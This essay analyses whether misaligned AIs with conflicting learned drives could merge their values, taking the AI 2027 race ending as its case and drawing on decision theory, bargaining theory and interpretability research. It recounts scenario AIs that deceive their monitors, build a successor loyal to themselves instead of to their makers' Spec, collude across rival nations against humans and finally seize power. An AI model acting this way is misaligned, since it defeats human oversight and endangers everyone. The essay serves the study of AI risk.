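# Could misaligned AIs with messy learned drives merge their values?

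## What AI 2027 says about the AIs' drives and their merger

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might escape human control before the end of the decade. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, each use their AI models to build better ones. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human, and some of the company's researchers suspect that it is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers did not want. The scenario then has two endings. In one, a committee slows the work down. In the other, called the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in 2030 an AI kills nearly everyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought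 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

In the race ending of AI 2027, which turns out badly, the American and Chinese superintelligences (AIs far better than the best humans at every kind of thinking) agree in 2029 to merge. A merger here means that two AIs design one successor together that acts on the values of both, and let it replace them. That seems manageable if each side can write down what it wants, but the American side's values go back to an earlier AI that could not have done so. Its values were a mix of habits and urges left over from training, and it had not worked out which ones it meant to keep. Could systems like that find out what they value, agree on it and build it into a successor? AI 2027 says very little about how the merger happened, so this section follows the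 values from one model to the next.

### From Agent-4 to Consensus-1

In AI 2027, a model first learns to predict internet text, which gives it a great deal of knowledge and the ability to imitate any sort of author. Further training on instructions gives it a basic personality and what AI 2027 calls "drives". A drive is a learned tendency to pursue or avoid something, strengthened by training and not derived from any overall goal. For example, a model does better on its tasks when it has understood them clearly, so over many rounds training strengthens whatever in the network pushes it towards a clear understanding, until it seeks one as a matter of course. AI 2027 also lists effectiveness, knowledge and self-presentation, which is the habit of showing one's results in the best possible light. It says in a footnote that some of this is speculation, because researchers cannot read a large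 network's drives directly and have to guess at them from its behaviour.

OpenBrain also has a document, the Spec, which states the goals and principles it wants its AIs to have. By the time of Agent-4, the Spec has little influence. Agent-4 regards it much as many chief executives regard industry regulations, and breaks its honesty rules every day.

Agent-4's main job is to do the research for its successor, Agent-5, and it wants Agent-5 to be loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the Spec. It has 300,000 copies of itself to work on this, each running at about 60 times human speed, but it lacks a clear idea of what Agent-5 should be loyal to. Kokotajlo and colleagues give Agent-4 "a sprawling collection of conflicting heuristics" rather than a tidy goal, and they compare it to a human in this respect. Its values can fairly be called messy, because they consist of many drives, rules and habits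 that conflict, depend on context and have no fixed ranking.

Agent-4 has strong drives to learn, to grow and to keep producing impressive research. It faces partly philosophical questions about which of its preferences are its real goals, and which are urges it does not endorse or strategies that were only a means to something else. Agent-4 "decides to punt on most of these questions" and designs Agent-5 around one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is to gather power and resources and remove threats, so that Agent-4 can go on growing and flourishing in whatever ways it wants. This is deferral, where an agent builds a successor to protect its interests now and leaves the exact content of its values for later.

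AI 2027 distinguishes Agent-5's goal from Agent-4's in a footnote. Agent-5 wants to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-4's own goals are a mess of "drives and heuristics and ideals" that points roughly towards doing more of what it did in training: research, coding and maths problems, impressing automated graders, and strengthening the collective of its own copies. It still has a lot of philosophy and "soul-searching" to do about these goals. Agent-4 gives Agent-5 the simpler goal because it expects to be better placed afterwards to pursue its own complicated ones.

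Agent-5 arrives in November 2027. By then Agent-4 has developed the tools to understand its own cognition, and it uses them to untangle its circuits "into something sensible and rational", with much of the network rewritten as readable code. Agent-5 has none of Agent-4's muddle. It deceives the people who monitor it, gains more autonomy each month and becomes a trusted adviser to most of the American government. By mid-2028 it has run at about 200 times human speed for half a year, so about a century has passed within the collective of its copies. AI 2027 points out that this is long enough for institutions to rise and fall and for new ideologies to spread.

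Only DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, sees what Agent-5 is doing, because it recognises what it would do itself if it had the chance. The two AIs have "somewhat different" misaligned goals, so they are not natural allies, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each then helps to talk its own country into an enormous arms build-up, and in 2029 they propose a way out, in which a "consensus" successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Its official goal is for America, China and everybody else to flourish. The superintelligences of both nations design it and its hardware together, so that each can check the other's work. The plan is in fact a bargain between two misaligned AIs that would rather not fight. AI 2027 says that Consensus-1 "inherits the distorted values of both parents, and has no rival."

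It waits until it is sure of winning, then kills almost all humans with biological weapons in mid-2030. By 2035 it has remade the surface of the Earth as "Agent-4's version of utopia", full of datacenters, laboratories and particle colliders. The remade Earth also has bioengineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in office-like settings all day, looking at readouts and excitedly approving of everything, because their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

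### What the story leaves open

AI 2027 gives two accounts of where Agent-5 comes from, and they do not obviously fit together. In one, Agent-5 is the same network as Agent-4, with its spaghetti code rewritten in a few elegant lines. In the other, it is a new agent with a new goal, which Agent-4 chose because it could not yet state its own. The accounts could be reconciled if Agent-4 cleaned up its machinery for thinking and replaced its old drives with the new goal. But AI 2027 describes the old networks as "millions of conflicting heuristics and imperatives" piled on top of one another. To clean them up, Agent-4 would have to decide which imperatives to keep, and that looks a lot like the question about its own goal that it had just put off.

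The order of events makes this odder. Agent-4 postpones the question when, according to AI 2027, it has minimal knowledge of how AI goals work, and only later gains a deep understanding of its own mind. One would expect it to reopen the question then, and perhaps it does. OpenBrain keeps copies of Agent-4 running to help monitor Agent-5, so they could still reconsider it, but the story never shows them doing so.

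AI 2027 describes the merger in two ways that imply different designs. In the main text, Consensus-1 inherits the values of its parents. In a footnote, it "serves the interest of its parent AIs", as Agent-5 served the interests of Agent-4. A successor that inherits values has to contain them in some form, so somebody must have extracted them from Agent-4 and put them in a form that a Chinese partner could inspect. A successor that serves interests needs only to know whose interests they are and to keep the means of satisfying them available. Consensus-1 could then have been finished while Agent-4's drives were still unresolved, and the merger would have been an agreement to look after two parties, each of which might settle its wishes later.

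The utopia of 2035 suggests that someone has sorted out at least some of the drives by then. The clearest case is the approving creatures. An AI might, on reflection, disown a craving for approval picked up from graders during training, seeing it as an urge or an outdated strategy. Instead, someone decided to keep the craving and devote part of the Earth to it. That may have been Agent-4 after its soul-searching, Agent-5 during its inner century, or Consensus-1 making its best guess about what an ancestor wanted. Less sorting may have been needed, because an AI with a whole solar system to build in could give each drive its own space and never rank them. It would still need a list of the drives, though, and separate spaces would not help where two drives make incompatible demands on the same thing. AI 2027 does not describe how any of this was done.

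AI 2027 says even less about the Chinese side. It notes that the Chinese counterpart of Agent-4 also has a place in the utopia and may have somewhat different goals or drives, but it omits the details because this "didn't seem important". That is reasonable in a story about what happens to humans, who die either way, but it leaves out half of the merger. The phrase "counterpart of Agent-4" suggests that DeepCent-2, too, acted for some earlier and messier system, but AI 2027 doesn't say whether that system's drives resembled Agent-4's, whether it had sorted them out, or what the two AIs did where the drives clashed.

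### How training could produce such drives

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, sets out six possibilities for what Agent-3, the model before Agent-4, might want. It might adopt the goals in the Spec, the goals its developers intended, or a distorted version of either. It might want reward itself, the signal that training uses to strengthen some behaviours over others. It might acquire proxies, which are goals that correlated with reward during training but do not elsewhere. Or it might adopt something else, such as the habits of AIs in science fiction or a moral theory it had reasoned its way into.

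Agent-4's drives are proxies. Kokotajlo gives a small real example, an experiment in which researchers trained a tiny neural network to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right part of the maze. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the network went straight past it to the top right corner. It had learned something like a rule to go to that corner and then look for cheese. Nothing in training had distinguished this rule from the intended one, and it happened to be easier for the network to learn. The network is far simpler than Agent-4, but the experiment shows that a system can perform well in training and still learn a goal nobody gave it.

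Some proxies are useful for almost any goal. The literature calls them instrumentally convergent goals, and the usual examples are knowledge, resources and power. An AI that benefits from learning new things across many tasks may develop curiosity, and one that keeps getting stuck in repetitive situations may develop something like boredom. Kokotajlo also imagines a model that played thousands of video games early in its training and is still drawn to rising numbers. If its office software had a score counter, the model would neglect its work to make the counter go up.

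Kokotajlo describes how training could turn a means into an end. Training on text produces a system that can play any role, and training on instructions fixes it in one role, roughly the helpful and honest assistant that the company intended. Long training on practical tasks then distorts this character. Its idea of honesty narrows, and it starts to put helpfulness first whenever the two conflict. Meanwhile the model has learned that good assistants gather information, collect resources and flatter people. At first it reasons each time that information is useful for the task and that the task is what the user wants. This reasoning uses computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually reduces it until the model hardly ever does it. The AI then wants information for its own sake. Later its goals change more slowly, partly because it has learned to play along with whatever the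 training rewards.

If drives form this way, that would explain why Agent-4 has trouble telling its real goals from its old strategies. When a strategy becomes a drive, the reasoning that once justified it is lost, so an AI looking inward would find only a pull towards more information. It could perhaps reconstruct the drive's history, but it could not tell from that history whether to keep the drive.

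### Two ways of having several goals

An AI may well end up with several of these goals at once, and Kokotajlo distinguishes two ways of combining them. In a weighted compromise, an agent pursues several goals at the same time and trades them off at fixed rates. A human example is someone who gives a tenth of their income to charity, spends dozens of hours a year choosing the charities, and also wants a family and a career. In an if-else compromise, the agent pursues different goals in different circumstances, without trading them off. A human example is someone who believes they live for the good of humanity and in practice thinks only about their career, but will immediately ruin a good suit to pull a drowning child out of a pond.

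The difference shows in what the agent fails to do. Kokotajlo describes a company that maximises profit but would throw everything into disaster relief if a disaster struck on its doorstep. If it were really weighing relief against profit, it would give some money to relief elsewhere in the world, or at least draw up a plan for a disaster nearby. It does neither. Outside the triggering situation the second goal has no pull at all. (The network in the maze is built on the same pattern, with the corner as the condition and the cheese as the goal that waits behind it.)

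This difference matters a good deal for a merger. An agent with a weighted compromise can contribute definite trade-off rates, because its choices already show how much of one goal it would give up for another. An if-else agent has no such rates. It could contribute its list of conditions, but those refer to situations from its own past, and the successor will face different ones. Kokotajlo notes that an if-else agent can often serve all its goals better by rewriting itself into a weighted one, since it stops missing easy chances to serve one goal while busy with another. That rewrite would be a small merger inside a single mind, and it would also need weights, which nothing in the agent's behaviour so far has fixed.

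An agent may have steady goals only within a familiar range of situations. Kokotajlo gives the example of two friends who share a background and profess the same values, but who take an introductory philosophy class and find that they disagree sharply about trolley problems and utopias. Either might have answered differently after watching another film the night before, or if someone they fancied had made a different face. He suspects that some advanced AIs will be like this, consistent in the sorts of situation they trained on but unpredictable, though still very competent, in strange ones. Agent-4 trained mostly on research and coding, so deciding what should become of the solar system would be a strange situation for it, and on this view its decision might depend on similar accidents.

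Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, the scenario's three main authors, each estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. Several goals can feature prominently at once, so the columns add up to far more than 100%.

| What features prominently in Agent-3's goals | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals written in the Spec | 25% | 5% | 40% |
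| The goals the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and instrumentally convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| An if-else compromise among these | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| A weighted compromise among these | 40% | 90% | 80% |

All three authors rate the if-else compromise at 80% or more, though these are guesses and they describe themselves as extremely uncertain. None rates the weighted kind higher than the if-else kind, and Kokotajlo thinks it only half as likely. So the people who wrote the merger into AI 2027 expected values that are harder to merge, at least in the model one generation before Agent-4.

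### How firmly the authors hold to it

In an August 2026 interview for AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland said the team had made itself pick one specific possibility for the AIs' goals (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*). It chose AIs that come to want instrumentally convergent goals for their own sake. Speaking from memory, he put the chance of that outcome at "maybe 10% or 20%". This need not conflict with the 50 to 80% in the table, which covers any proxy or convergent goal that plays a large part in Agent-3, while Lifland was talking about the whole of what the story depicts. When the host suggested that the team had just chosen something that did not seem totally crazy, Lifland said that sounded about right.

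He also remembered the team imagining that the AIs had a bunch of competing drives, became capable enough to think philosophically, and began to ask how to reconcile the drives or whether to fit them into some overall framework. In the process, they adopted the convergent goals as their top goal. This differs slightly from the published version, in which Agent-4 puts most of the question off and still has its soul-searching ahead of it. The two versions may be much the same in practice. An AI that has not decided what it wants has good reason to collect power and knowledge in the meantime, and from outside it would be hard to tell from an AI that wants only power and knowledge. The difference matters for a merger, because the undecided AI would still have something to add to the agreement later.

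The group's next large scenario does not revise any of this. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, present a recommendation and not a prediction: the American and Chinese governments strike a deal and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Scott Alexander, who also worked on both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it starts from a timeline much like that of AI 2027 and then has people make better decisions, so Agent-4's heirs never get the chance to merge. (In a separate follow-up from January 2026, Veld (2026), in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, does bring back a Consensus-1, but one that enforces a treaty between its makers.)

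The newer plan, *AI 2040*, has the same gap, though here the AIs have to reconcile human values. In the best case Alexander describes, researchers replace today's "weird machine-learning-kludge-based AIs" with more mathematical ones about which they can prove things. Each country then gives its AIs its own values, or leaves that to companies and individuals, and the AIs settle the conflicts by "incomprehensible economic bargaining among themselves". Alexander does not say how this bargaining would work. In an online discussion, a reader asked about the hard philosophical problems that the plan leaves to AIs. Someone from the team conceded that making AIs philosophically competent enough "may be very difficult and not happen by default", and that the team should have thought about it more carefully.

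## The case that merging is simple for agents with known values

Neither scenario describes how the AIs reach their bargain. Long before, writers on AI had described one way it could work for AIs that know exactly what they want. Each AI has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and the AI prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. The two AIs agree on how much weight each function gets, add the weighted functions together, and build a successor that maximises the sum. If both AIs know both functions, merging takes only a negotiation over the weights and some arithmetic.

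### The values handshake

In *trade or merge?* (2008), a post to a mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies can trade, but they have to haggle, enforce their contracts, and miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging removes some of these problems but adds new ones, because managers and staff do not always pursue the owners' interests. Dai thought that AIs could avoid these new problems by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their two utility functions, and giving it all their information and assets. Each would need to inspect the new AI only during its construction, which seems much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. The joint design of Consensus-1 allows the same kind of inspection. If Dai was right, any society of AIs might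 merge voluntarily into one.

Scott Alexander's version is better known, and *Values handshakes*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, quotes it at length. In it, humans have made an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in Andromeda have made one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If the two fought, either might lose everything, both would spend resources on weapons, the winner might be left too weak to hold off a third party, and the loser might do something terrible, even destroy the universe. Both may also be able to predict who would win, so there would be little point in fighting. If both put the paperclip AI's chance of victory at 60%, they can instead rewrite themselves as a single AI that wants paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". Alexander prefers this to a treaty that gives each side half the universe, because the merged AI can use every resource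 for whatever it makes best, and outsiders cannot turn the two sides against each other.

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai drew two conclusions for AI safety. AIs that can merge do not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans should not rely on AIs finding human law useful enough to preserve. And an AI that lets humans shut it down probably cannot merge with one that doesn't, which would leave it at a competitive disadvantage.

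The same pressure would apply to AIs with messy values. If merging is beneficial, an AI that can specify its values will do better than one that cannot, so AIs would have a strong reason to clarify their values. They might not have to write them down as a formula. It could be enough to find the part of each AI's neural network that scores outcomes and have the successor maximise a weighted average of the two scores.

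### Why a weighted sum

The sum may look like an arbitrary choice. The successor could maximise the product of the two utilities instead, or look after whichever parent is doing worse. The usual argument for the sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, about how a society should combine the preferences of its members. Applied to a merger, it has three assumptions:

- Each parent's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
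- The successor's preferences satisfy them too.
- If both parents think one prospect at least as good as another, the successor agrees. Economists call this the Pareto condition.

A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Expected utility theory has four axioms. Completeness means that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if it prefers one prospect to a second and the second to a third, it also prefers the first to the third. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* gives plain versions of the other two. Independence means that adding the same chance of a third prospect to each of two prospects does not change which is better. Continuity means that if the agent ranks three prospects as best, middling and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middling one, and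 another is worse.

Given all this, as Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states the result, the observer's utility function is affine in terms of the individuals'. For a merger of two AIs that means

W = a·U₁ + b·U₂ + c,

where W is the successor's utility function, U₁ and U₂ are the parents', a and b are weights that are never negative, and c is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

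When both parents are indifferent between two prospects, the Pareto condition makes the successor indifferent too, so the expected utility it assigns to a prospect can depend only on the expected utilities the parents assign. Expected utility is an average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If each parent's utility for a prospect is halfway between its utilities for two others, the successor's must be halfway too. This holds only if the successor's utility is a weighted sum of the parents' utilities, plus a constant. The weights cannot be negative, because the successor would then sometimes oppose a change that both parents want.

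A different rule can leave everyone worse off, as the LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* points out for an AI that serves all of humanity. Suppose the successor scores each outcome by how well the worse-off parent does. A world of only paperclips is worth 10 to the first parent and 0 to the second, a world of only thumbtacks is worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second, and an inefficient mixture is worth 4 to each. Both parents would prefer a coin toss between the two pure outcomes, which gives each an expected value of 5. But the successor scores the coin toss 0, because one parent gets nothing whichever way the coin lands, so it chooses the mixture, which scores 4.

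Mongin notes that Sen and others objected to Harsanyi's use of the theorem to argue for utilitarianism. That dispute is about ethics and does little to weaken the case for merging. Two AIs that want to merge need a successor that won't pass up something both of them would prefer, but they don't need the result to be fair or good.

To merge, agents with known values also need to agree on probabilities. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai imagined two AIs in front of a locked safe. Trying a combination costs a dollar, and each AI values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they believe in different combinations because they started with different priors. On its own, each would pay to try, since the expected value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination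 a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from trying either, and not try. Both AIs can predict this, so they refuse to merge. Pooling evidence might bring superintelligences' beliefs closer together, but Dai's two AIs disagree before they have any evidence to pool.

### Units, weights and bargaining

The weights mean nothing until the two agents' utilities have a common unit. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a thousand doesn't change its choices, so its behaviour can't show which scale is the real one. In a sum, though, the larger numbers would outweigh the other agent's utilities. Johannes Treutlein, who has written about cooperation between agents with different values, remarks that this raises the old debate about comparing one person's utility with another's. The question becomes how to normalise the scales.

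One convention scales each agent's utilities so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. If one agent's worst outcome is far worse than the rest, its ordinary preferences all sit in a narrow band near the top of the scale, and it has very little influence on ordinary choices. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. Suppose one AI cares only about its own project, while a second cares equally about both. If they add their utilities, the first AI's project counts three times as much as the second's.

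With a common unit, the ratio of the weights sets the rate at which the successor trades one value for another. With weights of 0.6 on paperclips and 0.4 on thumbtacks, it would give up a paperclip for more than one and a half thumbtacks. *A fungibility theorem*, another LessWrong post, makes the same point about a single agent with several values, for whom an hour should be worth a definite number of dollars.

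This complicates Alexander's 60–40 mix. If each AI values every extra item as much as the last, the successor gains 0.6 from each paperclip and 0.4 from each thumbtack. If a lump of matter makes as many paperclips as thumbtacks, the successor will make only paperclips. It will make both only if some resources suit thumbtacks much better, or if the parents care less about each extra item as they get more of them. For instance, if each parent's utility rises with the logarithm of its share of the universe, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce a 60–40 split.

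So the AIs can't simply use their chances of victory as weights, and they need some way to bargain. Under the best-known rule, John Nash's, they measure each AI's gain relative to what it would get without a deal, then choose the option with the largest product of gains. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the universe. The paperclip AI can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the universe from fighting, and the thumbtack AI 0.32. If each values only its share, Nash's rule gives each AI half of the 0.20 they save by not fighting, for final shares of 0.58 and 0.42. The rule also avoids the problem of units, because multiplying one AI's scale by a thousand multiplies every product by a thousand, so the same option still has the largest product.

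This bargaining rule is still only one of several, and it rewards threats. An AI that can credibly threaten to cause damage lowers what the other would get without a deal, so it gets better terms. In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander also suggested that a powerful AI might give a weaker one's values extra weight, as a kind of insurance against having been the weaker one itself, and that this might simplify the calculation. One reader of the essay wrote in their notes that this is "much more tricky" than Alexander imagines.

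Dai found a case in which no fixed weighting of two AIs' utilities would be acceptable to both. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, the other gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples, and anything less is worth 0. A successor that maximised the sum would pursue whichever goal had the better chance, even if the difference was tiny. The AI with the slightly worse chance would get almost nothing from the merger and would refuse it. Both would accept a fair coin toss to choose the goal, but a standard utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes. Dai concluded that rational AIs might agree to merge only into an irrational one, and that the standard definition of rationality needed expanding.

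Vladimir Slepnev, who comments on LessWrong as cousin it, proposes the neater solution of tossing the coin before building the successor. The AIs bargain over how likely each set of weights should be, draw one set at random, and build an ordinary maximiser with those weights. In Dai's case, each AI gets an even chance of a successor that serves it alone. The paperclip and thumbtack AIs could do the same with odds of 58 to 42.

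The agents need to draw lots only when their agreed deal lies on a flat stretch of the Pareto frontier, the set of deals that neither side can improve on without hurting the other. Along a flat stretch, the weights that make the agreed deal best make the neighbouring deals equally good, so the successor has no reason to choose the one its parents agreed on. Slepnev expects this to be rare. On this view, realistic agents have more complicated preferences than wanting as much as possible of one cake, so the frontier will curve and a single set of weights will make the agreed deal better than any other.

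### What a messy agent would have to supply

Paperclips, thumbtacks and staples are convenient examples because an AI that wants only one of them doesn't have to weigh its own goals against each other. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that in discussions of AI risk more widely, the AIs people picture often end up "pretty utilitarian-y". The paperclip maximiser, a favourite example of the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, looks a lot like a utilitarian whose sole aim is to fill the universe with one sort of pattern. But in principle the worry about misaligned AIs also covers goals like a "kludge of weird gradient-descent-implanted proxy stuff", meaning whatever jumble of drives training happened to leave behind. The problem is especially acute in the literature on merging, which shows how to combine AIs that each have a single goal. Agent-4 has many drives and has not combined them even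 for itself.

In one example, agent A has drives for research and approval, and agent B has settled values. They must choose one of three plans together, and their utilities count equally. A is research-heavy if it gives research a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, and approval-heavy if the weights are reversed.

| Plan | Research score | Approval score | Value to A if research-heavy | Value to A if approval-heavy | Value to B | Total if A is research-heavy | Total if A is approval-heavy |
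|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 11 |

If A is research-heavy, the best joint plan is Z, with a total of 11. If A is approval-heavy, it is Y, with a total of 12. Suppose A is research-heavy but has misjudged itself, and the two agents build their successor on the approval-heavy weights. The successor picks Y, so A gets 2 instead of 6, and B gets 4 instead of 5 even though it reported its own values perfectly. The weighted sum was supposed to prevent choices like this, where another plan would have been better for both agents. B therefore has good reason to care whether A knows its own values, as well as whether A is honest.

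But A does not need to know its weights exactly. Z has the highest total whenever the weight on research is above 0.3, so a rough estimate can be enough to get the right successor. If A thinks it is equally likely to be research-heavy or approval-heavy, its expected values for X, Y and Z are 5, 5 and 6. The totals are then 5, 9 and 11, so Z is best. Y becomes the better choice only if A is more than five-sixths sure that it is approval-heavy. The opposite mistake, in which the successor assumes that an approval-heavy A is research-heavy, is also milder, because A gets 6 instead of 8 and B gains.

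The result can also depend on the units. If B had reported the same values on a scale three times as large, as 0, 12 and 15, Z would beat Y by 21 to 20 even with an approval-heavy A. Nash's rule avoids this. If both agents get 0 without a deal, it picks Z for a research-heavy A and Y for an approval-heavy one, whichever scale B uses. But it still needs A's utilities as an input, so it does not help with A's mistake about itself.

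Comparing the drives within A raises the same problem of units. A score of 10 for research and a score of 10 for approval are comparable only because the example stipulates it. Bargaining doesn't help much here, because it relies on what each party would get without a deal. Two AIs can base their terms on that, but a drive has no such alternative because it can't leave the agent it belongs to.

*A fungibility theorem* shows that an agent that has never traded off its values at consistent rates can often do better on all of them by adopting a set of weights. Suppose A currently chooses between X and Y by tossing a coin, so that it expects 5 for research and 5 for approval. If it adopts any research weight between 0.4 and 0.6, it will choose Z and get 6 for both. A doesn't need to discover its true weights, since any in this range is an improvement. But with a research weight of 0.2, it would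 choose only Y and get nothing for research. Which weights are an improvement also depends on what the agent believes, as Dai and others commented on that post, so weights that look like a gain on every value today may not look that way tomorrow.

Dai's first post on merging already touched on this difficulty. The argument might seem to assume that intelligence is only optimisation, which Dai had disputed elsewhere. Dai suggested that an AI could first satisfy the goals that don't fit this model, such as getting answers to philosophical questions, and then treat the rest as optimisation. Agent-4 would also have to do the philosophy first, because its open questions are about which of its preferences are real goals.

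### When there is no complete ranking

If A has weights but doesn't know them, it can average over the possibilities, and the theorem still applies. If it has no definite weights, its preferences are incomplete. There are then prospects it cannot rank, so it does not satisfy the first of Harsanyi's assumptions. Economists represent such an agent by a set of utility functions. It prefers one prospect to another only if every function in the set agrees, and otherwise it leaves them unranked. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) notes that in some economic examples the decision maker really is several agents, each with its own utility function. A collection of competing drives looks rather like such a group.

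Suppose A's set contains every research weight from 0.2 to 0.8. A cannot rank any two of the three plans, because for each pair some of its weights favour one plan and some favour the other. Adding B's values makes Z beat X for every weight in A's set, so the successor can discard X, but it still cannot rank Y and Z.

A weaker form of Harsanyi's theorem holds when preferences are incomplete. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, showed that under the Pareto condition each of the successor's utility functions must be a weighted sum of one function from each parent's set. But the successor may keep just one of these combinations and drop the others. In the example, it could keep only the approval-heavy version of A, firmly prefer Y, and still satisfy the Pareto condition.

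Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a further condition that would prevent this. If no parent thinks one prospect at least as good as another, the successor shouldn't think so either. A does not think Y at least as good as Z, because it reserves judgement, and B thinks Y is worse. So a successor that prefers Y breaks the new condition, while one that prefers Z over Y does not, since B shares that preference. Kurata and Nakamura prove that their condition forces the successor to respect every combination of the parents' utility functions, provided that there is at least one pair of outcomes that all the functions rank the same way. (For two AIs, peace and mutual destruction would probably do.)

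The drawback is that the successor may be as indecisive as its parents. If both parents have the same set of utility functions, the two conditions together give the successor that same set, and so the same gaps in its preferences. It would then need another rule for how to act when its functions disagree, which neither theorem provides. The theorem also allows some weights to be zero, so a successor that ignored A and served only B would satisfy both conditions. A would have to prevent that in the bargaining.

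Preferences that depend on context can be worse than incomplete ones, because they can form a cycle. Wei (2025), in *Measure of Morality*, gives an example about dividing welfare between two people. Someone who cares about equality prefers (6, 6) to (5, 9), because everyone gets the same. They prefer (6, 7) to (6, 6), because one person gains and nobody loses. And they prefer (5, 9) to (6, 7), because neither is equal and the total is higher. Each judgement seems sensible, but no utility function fits all three, because it would have to give (5, 9) a higher number than itself. *AI 2027* describes an if-else compromise between goals as quite likely for Agent-3. Such a compromise can produce the same kind of cycle, because the agent's goals switch with the circumstances, and an agent with cyclic preferences has no utility function to put into the sum.

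One repair is to include the circumstances in the description of each outcome. Suppose A gives more weight to research in the laboratory and more to approval in front of its graders. Research in the laboratory and research in front of graders then count as different goods, each with its own utility, and the contradiction disappears. But A has only had to trade research against approval within each setting, so its choices don't show how much of what it wants in the laboratory it would give up for what it wants in front of the graders. The successor would have to make that choice whenever the two competed for the same matter and energy.

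## The case that AIs could work out their values by studying themselves

If an AI's choices don't show how it would trade one drive against another, it may still be able to find out by studying its own network. On this view, the AI's values are something it doesn't yet know, and an AI that does research better than any human should be able to discover them. Agent-4 would also have an advantage over a human who wonders what they really want, because its drives are somewhere in a network stored as a file that it can copy, run and alter.

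In the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that AIs are no more born understanding their own cognition than humans are born understanding neuroscience. Agent-4's advantage is the amount of thinking it can do. At 60 times human speed, its 300,000 copies get through about 1.5 million years of human thinking in a month. OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers, plus copies of the weaker Agent-3, whose judgement they can't trust. In the AXRP interview, Lifland guessed that Agent-4 puts at least a thousand times as much thinking into aligning its successor as humans would have, after adjusting for quality. The Agent-5 collective then has its subjective century to continue the work.

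### From tiny networks to Agent-4

Agent-4's method is interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings to find out what it computes and why. It has plenty of cheap, high-quality labour, which favours research that takes a lot of thought and relatively little computing power. Humans will also struggle to follow the work, which suits an AI with something to hide. An appendix to AI 2027 sketches four steps:

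1. Agent-4 runs huge numbers of small experiments on tiny networks and builds theories to explain what it sees. One puzzle is grokking, where a network seems to have stopped improving and then, after much more training, suddenly gets new examples right.
2. It uses these theories to write out clear and more efficient algorithms for what small networks do, such as recognising images or predicting text as well as GPT-2, an early language model. Human researchers have already done something similar for networks that add numbers.
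3. It finds out which of its techniques still work on larger networks, and improves them until they scale.
4. It turns them on itself and identifies the important circuitry in Agent-4.

Kokotajlo and colleagues mainly use these steps to explain why Agent-5 is so much more capable. The usual training method, gradient descent, makes small changes to a network that each have to help immediately, so it can get stuck with a clumsy design, as evolution did with the human eye. It also tends to produce many special-purpose tricks where one general method would work better. An AI that understood its own circuits could replace the tricks it uses for arithmetic with a perfect calculator.

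None of the four steps mentions goals. The argument works only if methods good enough to find an arithmetic circuit will also find a craving for approval and show how much it matters. They might, but a craving, unlike arithmetic, may be spread across the network. Lifland told AXRP that the technical details were an "existence proof" of something the team found plausible, and that they were not at all confident in the specifics.

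### How much of this researchers can do now

Even the tiny networks have been hard to explain. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss some small networks that learned group operations, the rules mathematicians use to describe symmetries. In 2023 one team explained how the networks did it. In 2024 another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader one that covered them. Barez and colleagues conclude that several explanations can remain consistent with all the evidence, even after extensive reverse engineering. If that happened with Agent-4, two lists of drives could both fit everything it had done but imply different choices about what to do with the solar system.

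Current methods explain only a fraction of what large models do. AI agents already carry out some of the research, choosing tools and running experiments on other models. This is a modest version of Agent-4's programme. Barez and colleagues report that tools for looking inside a model have not clearly helped these agents so far.

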